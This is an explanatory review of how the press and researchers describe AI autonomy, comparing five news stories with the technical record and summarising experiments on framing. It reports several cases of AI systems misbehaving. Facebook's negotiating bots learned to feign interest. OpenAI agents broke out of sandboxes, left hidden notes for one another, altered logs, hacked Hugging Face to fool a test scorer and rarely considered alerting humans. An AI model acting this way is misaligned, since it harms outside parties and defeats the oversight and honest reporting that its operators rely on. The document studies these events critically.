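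The survey cannot show whether calling AI a friend makes people trust it, whether trusting it leads people to call it a friend, or whether frequent use leads to both. Respondents also gave their metaphor before they answered questions about trust, so the first answer may have coloured the second. Cheng and colleagues state that their data do not support causal conclusions. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which people read different wordings.

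### Tool or coworker

People who build AI also disagree about what to call it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Software grouped words used in similar contexts into topics, and the interviewer then asked people about those topics. The interviews are therefore not fully independent evidence that the topics matter, but they show how people use the words, which the software could not do.

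Three arguments recurred: whether to build AI by writing rules or by letting it learn from data, whether to speed up its development or slow it down, and whether it is more like a tool or a coworker. One interviewee called the coworker idea "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. Another thought a current system deserved the status of "an early proto-entity".

Anthis and colleagues think that this last argument treats several questions as one. Earlier research on robots had distinguished six forms of autonomy, including operational, physical and cognitive autonomy. In the interviews and texts, people mostly merged these into a single scale from tool to coworker. On that scale, a system that runs unattended for longer seems closer to being a coworker, even if people still choose all its goals. This is an interpretation of how people talked, not a count of how they used the word "autonomous".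 The interviews also took place before agents could work unattended for days.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can lose their intended meaning in the same way. Investors may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" as just "Superintelligence is coming", and the warning may then encourage the race it was meant to slow. They cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. One founder's recollection shows that this can happen, but not how often. The study did not measure how any wording affected what companies or governments did.

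### Autonomy and self-improvement

None of these studies counts how often people say that AI is autonomous, improves itself or builds itself, so the nearest figures are for related ideas. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* finds that 45.5% of news articles centred on language models present the technology as an agent, while only 8.8% do so in explicitly mental terms. An article can present ChatGPT as an agent, for example by saying that it writes an essay, without suggesting that it works unsupervised. Articles centred on language models made up only 9.2% of all the AI articles in the study, so those using explicitly mental terms made up about 0.8%.

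There is less evidence on how common the language of self-improvement is. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 1.9% both before and after ChatGPT's launch, but an article can discuss AGI without predicting that AI will improve itself. In the metaphor survey, 2% of answers fell into the "lifeform" group, which covers things that grow and spread by themselves, possibly beyond human control. Some of those respondents were only comparing AI to a plant that uses what its surroundings provide.

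The existing tools would not easily fill the gap. If AnthroScore hid the name in "AI builds itself", it would leave "____ builds itself". "He builds itself" is ungrammatical, so RoBERTa would almost certainly rate "it" as more likely, and the sentence would score as non-human. The rules that count "AI creates content" would probably count this phrase too, but would group it with thousands of harmless sentences about software performing routine tasks.

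The collections are also too old. Their newspaper articles run no later than September 2024, and "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media only after Anthropic's essay of June 2026. Researchers could do a new count by searching for the phrases directly, but they would need to separate journalists' own words from quotations of company staff, and predictions from descriptions of the present. Without such a count, it is impossible to say whether "AI builds itself" has become a common way of describing AI or is the wording of a few widely shared headlines.

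## Five news stories compared with the technical record

Counting phrases shows how often people use them, but not whether a particular story was accurate. Checking accuracy means comparing what journalists wrote with what the people who built or investigated the system recorded. There is enough evidence to do this for five well-known stories about AI acting on its own, published between 2017 and 2026.

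### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained chatbots to negotiate, partly by having them bargain with each other. The bots earned points for good deals. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* repeats researcher Dhruv Batra's explanation that they earned none for keeping to English. With no penalty for doing so, the bots drifted into a private shorthand.

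The first reports were calm. One was *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident*, published on 20 June 2017 by Inquirer Technology, a Philippine news site. About six weeks later, coverage of the same facts was alarming. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". (Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that the company had shut the system down because "things got out of hand".

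The Independent reported a more mundane reason from Mike Lewis, another member of the team, who said the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people. A Facebook spokesperson said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the private language was interfering with the study, and that the system was an experiment, not a product. It is also doubtful that Facebook shut the system down. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, an Indian fact-check, found that the researchers had only reprogrammed the bots. The Independent did write that Facebook shut down "the chats", but this is a narrower claim than shutting down an AI system.

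The timing probably helped the alarming version spread. Snopes notes that Elon Musk had called AI an "existential threat" to civilisation in the same month. In a post that The Logical Indian reproduced, Batra said he returned from a conference to find social media full of articles about an "apocalyptic doomsday".

Much of the story was true, however. The bots had abandoned ordinary English without being told to, and the researchers did put a stop to it. The bots had also learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later appear to make a sacrifice by giving it up. This attracted much less attention than the private language but is arguably more worrying, because it means that training for good deals had produced a simple form of deception. The headlines were wrong mainly about the researchers' motive, since they presented a routine correction as a reaction to fear.

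### The drone that "killed" its operator

The second story described an event that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying targets but was sometimes told by a human operator to hold fire. In remarks quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for getting in the way. He said that after it was trained not to do that, it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

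News outlets repeated the account, sometimes adding to it, as in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

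The journalists who compared the drone to the Terminator made the story more lurid, but they didn't invent the test. Hamilton, a senior official, had described it in the past tense and said "we", so a reporter could have quoted him accurately and still published something false. Several outlets ran the story before the Air Force denied it. Asking for confirmation first might have prevented most of the damage.

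Hamilton continued to defend the reasoning. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* quotes his comment that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Stratton and Kehrt later pointed out in The War Horse that the denial did not rule out such behaviour. The logic is the same as with Facebook's bots. A system that loses points for killing the operator but not for destroying the tower has no incentive to spare the tower.

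The thought experiment assumes the drone could work out that the operator's orders were reducing its score, that the orders came through the tower, and that it could attack the tower. A real test would have to establish this. The story shows that a careless scoring rule would permit this behaviour, but it is not evidence that any drone in 2023 could have discovered it.

### Sakana's AI Scientist and "its own code"

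In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run experiments and write papers about them. The technology site Ars Technica focused on one detail of the announcement, under a headline that later changed. The original appears in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, and the later version in CIRICS's *Research AI model unexpectedly attempts to modify its own code*. The opening sentence also changed; the version in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) refers to the system's "own experiment code".

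The added word "experiment" matters because "its own code" can mean either the code a program is made of or the code it has written. The first meaning makes The AI Scientist sound like the self-rewriting seed AI that Yudkowsky described, while the second means only that it was editing code it had written.

The AI Scientist repeatedly revised an experiment script, starting from a template written by people, and separate software ran each version. In the code that Sakana released, the model edits only the script, not the software that runs it. The language model's weights did not change. The system therefore did not improve itself in any of the senses that researchers use, and a longer time limit would not have made it a better researcher.

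Sakana's paper describes three incidents, which the blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes. In one run, the script kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. In another, it saved copies of its results so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. The post presents the first incident as the AI "creating new instantiations of itself", but these were copies of a running experiment, not of the language model.

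Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a mundane explanation for the time limit from Jimmy Koppel, who had looked into the case in depth. The coding tool worked by showing the model an error message and asking for a fix. When the error was that time had run out, removing the limit was an obvious fix. The article also rightly notes that it isn't literally false to say the system edited its own code to remove its limitations. The sentence misleads because of what readers will take "its own code" to mean.

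Sakana still had a real problem, because the time limit was in a file that the model was supposed to edit, which made it not very secure. The researchers thought of the limit as something they had imposed, but the instructions in the released code include no rule against changing it. The published screenshots seem to come from an earlier version, so nobody outside the company can be sure what the model was given. Sakana's paper also acknowledged that the system ran with little isolation from the rest of the computer. A system that treats every obstacle as an error to fix can get past its limits without wanting more time or resources.

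### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts discussed whether the agents were conscious, announced a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, or declared humanity obsolete. Others seemed to propose a private language. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, described it as "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent".

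Many readers took the posts on Moltbook as evidence of what machines would discuss among themselves. Within days, reporters were finding people behind the most popular ones. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeats MIT Technology Review's description of the site as "AI theater". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure the human role, covering 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks.

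Li's method relies on the timing of posts. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An unattended agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.16, and gaps of 1, 1, 1, 20 and 2 hours give about 1.5. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

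Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for where six viral themes first appeared, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with agents that posted irregularly. Talk of "my human", which many readers found eerie, appeared in the site's own instructions. They suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

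These percentages are probably less reliable than they look. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7 and would not count as autonomous even if no human intervened. Moltbook's 44-hour outage after a security breach could also distort the scores. An agent with nineteen gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours would score above 1.5 unless the analyst removed the long gap.

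Li uses the shutdown to check the method, because every agent had to log in again afterwards. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents having to wait for their owners to reconnect them. But Li also reports that the share of regular posters jumped over the first three days, and contradicts the earlier explanation by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual help.

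The site's security failures provide better evidence of human involvement. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let anyone who knew about it post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

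However, a person who prompts an agent does not necessarily write its posts. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* found that AI had generated most of the text in its sample, but the few posts written by people drew far more than their share of attention. The sample is small, and GPTZero sells the kind of detector it used, but the result fits the other evidence. Models probably wrote most of the words on Moltbook, while people set up the agents' personalities, often prompted them to post, and had the most influence over the posts that became famous. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share that people wrote.

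The posts also give little support to the idea that the agents were plotting, regardless of who wrote them. Hostile posts about humanity made up 0.43% of the total before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. Plotting requires sustained conversation, and there was very little. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented in return only about 1% of the time.

Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* noted early that it was hard to tell agents imitating a social network from agents having one. Tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another's posts, on a scale no earlier experiment had come close to attempting. The main mistake was about who was responsible for the posts that alarmed people.

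### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark, in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions. Over several days, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and copied some private data.

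Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The next day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the AI had "swarmed" Hugging Face's database in "a multistep plot of its own creation". They reported that the aim was to steal the answers to the test.

METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), supports much of this account but gives a different motive. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

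Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they had read the benchmark's published description and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each string. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for information about the scorer, hoping to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, software classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records.

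OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed by submitting their strings at the start. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores, although it still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. "Stealing the answers" was therefore a reasonable early guess, but it left out the main purpose.

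#### Whether the agents went "rogue"

"Rogue" can mean disobedient or pursuing aims of one's own. The evidence for disobedience is very strong. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

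The evidence about aims is more mixed. The agents began with an assigned goal, passing the test, and most of what they did served it. But some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs to help the others, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." OpenAI lists agents taking on one another's goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. Such a goal did not come from OpenAI, but it was not clearly the agent's own either. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents would have done under different circumstances.

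#### "Swarm" and "secret notes"

"Swarm" is more accurate than it may sound, and the agents used the word themselves. They divided the work, recruited one another, and developed signals for telling others to wait or stop. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

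"The AI swarmed" is misleading if it suggests a single mind. It describes hundreds of separate runs, which did not all make the same choice, as one attacker. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One asked for objections to its plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a reply. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

The phrase "secret notes" in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, is also partly right. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data also showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small tests. But they were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The managers responsible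 did not know about the notes, but it is much less clear that the agents meant to hide them from people.

#### "Warning shot" and "accidental"

The phrase "warning shot" fits the incident well in the sense of an early sign of worse to come, and OpenAI has adopted it. The incident showed that agents could find unknown security flaws, coordinate with one another and attack an outside company without human direction. The literal meaning does not fit, because a warning shot is deliberate and meant to miss. Nobody at OpenAI ordered this attack, and it hit a real company.

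But the phrase also wrongly suggests that the break-in was the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed. One team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI fixed part of the problem and approved restarting the tests three days later. Its security alerts did not lead it to the agents until 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

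OpenAI had also run the tests without many of its usual safeguards. In later experiments, the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT made this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer. The company says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Stories about AI escaping tend to leave out these decisions, just as Moltbook's readers overlooked the people prompting the agents.

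The word "accidental" has the opposite weakness, because it can lead readers to underestimate what happened. Willison used it in his title, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) referred to the models' "accidental hack". The hack was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, but not for the agents, which wrote out plans, weighed objections and carried on.

#### How far to trust the findings

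METR's report also has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the period up to 13 July, which excludes the following week, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions.

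There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The breakdown of the agents' motives is therefore less reliable than the counts of agents and messages, which are fairly secure. What an agent writes before it acts is also imperfect evidence of why it acts.

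#### The supposed link to self-improvement

Some coverage connected the break-in to recursive self-improvement (RSI). The summary of the Axios explainer *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) says that recent cyber threats "hint at RSI", though the article concludes that RSI has not arrived. The connection is weak because no agent in METR's account trained a model or changed its weights, and the attack was an attempt to cheat on a test. The closest thing to improvement was the message board, where agents left notes and tools that gave later agents a head start. This is a little like an agent adding to its own harness, but it did not produce a better model.

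Scribner also writes that the agents showed signs of resisting shutdown. Wijk and colleagues do not include this among their main findings, and they describe several agents that knowingly risked ending their own runs to help the group.

The incident matters for the safety of automated research because it gives reason to worry about what RSI might produce, though it isn't a sign that RSI has begun. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, partly because training had rewarded the cheating. A company that relies on agents to build its next model could pass this behaviour on without noticing.

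### Where the five stories went wrong

| Story | Did the central event happen? | What the alarming version got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots | Yes | Why the researchers intervened |
| Air Force drone | No | The event itself |
| The AI Scientist | Yes | Which code the system was editing |
| Moltbook | In part | Who was behind the most famous posts |
| Hugging Face | Yes | The agents' main purpose, and how much OpenAI had contributed |

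Some of the alarming wording came from insiders rather than journalists. Hamilton described the drone test as one the Air Force had run, and Sakana's announcement presented the AI Scientist as modifying its own code. Well-known technologists promoted the most exciting interpretation of Moltbook. Quoting an insider is therefore not enough to make a story reliable, and the error in the drone story came entirely from quoting Hamilton.

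The Hugging Face story differs from the others because most of the alarm was still justified after the investigation. The corrected account of the agents' motive made them look no safer, since they had attacked another company to get around a check that did not exist. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that their abilities seemed to meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the level at which the company's policy requires it to halt further development until it has adequate safeguards. Someone who had learned from the earlier stories to dismiss every report of rogue AI would have been badly wrong about this one. Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed warnings about such behaviour as science fiction.

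Five hand-picked stories cannot show how often coverage misleads. These stories are famous partly because people disputed them, and fact-checkers have little reason to investigate an accurate report about a routine product. To estimate how common the errors are, researchers would need to check a random sample of AI stories against the technical record.

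## Experiments on whether wording changes what people believe

A misleading phrase matters most if readers come to believe what it implies, and showing whether they do requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then ask everyone the same questions. If the versions differ only in wording, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

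### Crime as a beast or a virus

Much of the reason to expect wording to change beliefs comes from research on how crime is described. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report described crime as a wild beast preying on the city for some students and as a virus infecting the city for others, with the same crime figures in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" readers mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The rest mainly proposed finding the causes of crime or social reforms, such as improving schools.

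The effect persisted when the two reports differed by a single word (71% against 54%). It disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the effect also held when people chose from a list of solutions.

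Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphors. They added a neutral version in which crime was "a problem", and scored people from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favourite measures involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Two of the experiments also measured opinions before people read the report. People favoured enforcement more after reading it, whichever version they saw, and in one case the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of that shift may have arisen because the question was about the country's ten largest cities beforehand and about crime-ridden Addison afterwards.

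Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had earlier rated it 59, but a new group in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform, then combined data from the largest of the four follow-ups with a new experiment of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers. Under the old classification, "virus" readers in the same data had chosen enforcement more often than "beast" readers.

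The reclassification is reasonable because it follows what people at the time took the answer to mean. But the result is fragile, because it changes direction when researchers reclassify that one answer. In a sample of 876 people, a gap of 4.4 points would arise by chance about one time in six. The published result was statistically significant in a model that also adjusted for readers' sex, age and politics.

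A cleaner test left out the disputed answer and had readers choose between more police patrols and education reforms. Among "beast" readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that a metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in this later test the shift was less than 8 points and the gap between the parties was 22. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found the effect, so it is probably real, but smaller and less dependable than the first experiments suggested.

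### Human-like verbs and general opinions of AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues directly tested whether wording changes what people believe about AI. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. About half read a version with human-like language, and the rest a plain version.

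The human-like version, for example, said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the human-like version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the plain one. The plain texts also named the companies that use these algorithms to influence what people buy and watch.

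Before and after reading, people answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers derived 13 measures from the answers and compared how much each group's views had changed on each one.

#### How a Bayes factor works

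Researchers often test for an effect with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. A small p-value is evidence of an effect, but a large one isn't evidence of no effect, because an experiment with too few people tends to produce large p-values even when the wording matters. Hou and colleagues wanted to find evidence for or against an effect, so they used Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another.

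Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that its chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Under the second hypothesis, each of the 21 possible totals has the same probability, about 4.8%. A fair coin gives ten heads 17.6% of the time, so ten heads produces a Bayes factor of 17.6 / 4.8, or about 3.7, in favour of a fair coin. Fifteen heads gives a Bayes factor of about 3.2 in favour of the other hypothesis. Thirteen heads is only weak evidence for a fair coin, with a Bayes factor of 1.6.

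By convention, a factor below 3 is inconclusive. A factor of 3 means that someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the favoured one a 75% probability. The factor also depends on how large an effect the second hypothesis predicts, because the data will more easily favour the first hypothesis if the second predicts huge effects. Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis with expected effects half as large and one and a half times as large, and the results were generally the same.

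#### What the readers' answers showed

When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on the question about teachers.

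To check that the experiment could have detected a change in beliefs, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers came to see AI's impact on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

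However, the danger articles made different claims from the neutral articles and also used vivid language, including a comparison with nuclear weapons and a ticking clock. No participants read the same warnings in plain language, so the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed.

The result on safety testing has another weakness. People answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more doubtfully, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever they had read. This doesn't affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

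The danger articles also produced no clear change in views about losing control of AI, but the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because there were only 97 readers. So the check showed that the method can detect a shift in people's overall attitude to AI, but not that it can detect a shift in their beliefs about control, which matter more for claims about self-improvement.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. Readers of the danger articles used more human-like language after reading than before. The researchers call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they call a factor of 2.9 weak elsewhere in the same analysis.

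### Trust in products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They showed 954 people descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. People then picked the product they would trust more.

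When people imagined using the products themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51.0%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49.0%). This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). With nearly 5,000 choices, the margin of error is only about 1.4 points, so any overall preference for human-like wording was probably very small.

In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, people preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants but plain descriptions of drones. In the second, the researchers changed the type of human-like language used for each pair, for instance from words about thinking to words about acting. People still preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants, which suggests that the type of product matters more than the type of language. But the researchers made many such comparisons, and a few would look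 significant by chance alone.

Participants had to choose one product from each pair, even if they trusted neither. Some said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The choices therefore show which description people preferred, but not how much they trusted the product. Plain language also had a drawback, since a few people didn't realise that the technically more accurate descriptions were about AI.

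### Responsibility for a mistake

Grammar can change how people assign blame for an accident. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a restaurant fire. Some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", while others read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team later replicated the result.

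Petersen and Almor tested whether wording affects how people assign responsibility, using a story about an invented chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommends a dangerous home cure. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital, and one dies. In the "agent" version, the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" and then "made an error". In the "instrument" version, a company designed the chatbot to give advice based on the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. The 122 students each read one version, then rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

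The chatbot's average responsibility rating was almost the same in both versions, 49.9 with the agent wording and 49.1 with the instrument wording. Petersen and Almor caution that averages summarize these data poorly because many answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Using a statistical model suited to such answers, they found that the effect of the wording depended on people's experience with AI (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). The agent wording raised responsibility ratings among people with little experience. It did not raise them among people with more experience, whose ratings tended to be lower with that wording. These opposite trends could cancel out in the averages.

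A z of 2.13 means the estimate was 2.13 times its standard error, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. It measures how clearly the effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. The students rated their own experience with AI after reading the story, and half rated it 10 or lower out of 100. Students with "more experience" may therefore still have known little about AI, and the finding may not apply to engineers.

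Petersen and Almor also report that the agent wording made people hold the company less responsible. But the average rating was slightly higher for the agent version (72) than for the instrument version (69), so this finding depends entirely on the statistical model. It needs a larger replication, but it would be worrying if it held up, because companies could shift blame onto their products by describing them as agents.

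Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), found that wording that presents an AI as an agent can make it seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Such wording also helped readers process verbs normally used for living things when an AI was the subject. Readers can make that kind of automatic inference without concluding, on reflection, that the AI has a mind.

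#### Changing what the AI does

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the events in a story instead of its wording. In every version, an AI system takes money by hacking bank accounts. The versions differed in who chose the goal and who chose the method. About 160 people each read one version and rated how much the AI and its user had caused the loss, from 0 to 100.

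| Version of the story | AI's rating as a cause | User's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

Letting the AI choose the method made a large difference to how responsible readers thought it was, but letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable further difference. This is surprising because choosing one's own goals is what distinguishes autonomy in the philosophical sense from operating unattended. Each version had only about 50 readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But if the result holds, telling people that humans set an AI's goals may do little to change how responsible they think it is.

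### Describing an AI as autonomous

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested autonomy more directly in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The autonomous Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time, while the other version can do neither. When a breeze cools the room, the autonomous Corion drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. Because it changes its own goals, it is autonomous in the philosophical sense as well as the engineering one.

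Three of the experiments varied autonomy. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). The values for the second and third experiments are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | People | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans | Corion's perceived ability to feel |
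|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | 0.28 | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.30 |
| Autonomy and feelings | 741 | 0.24 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Repeat without the labels | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.24 |

Reading about the autonomous Corion made people see AI in general as more harmful in all three experiments, though the effect was smallest in the largest one. If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the autonomous version would have about a 58% chance of giving the higher harm rating with a *d* of 0.28, and about a 53% chance with a *d* of 0.11, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

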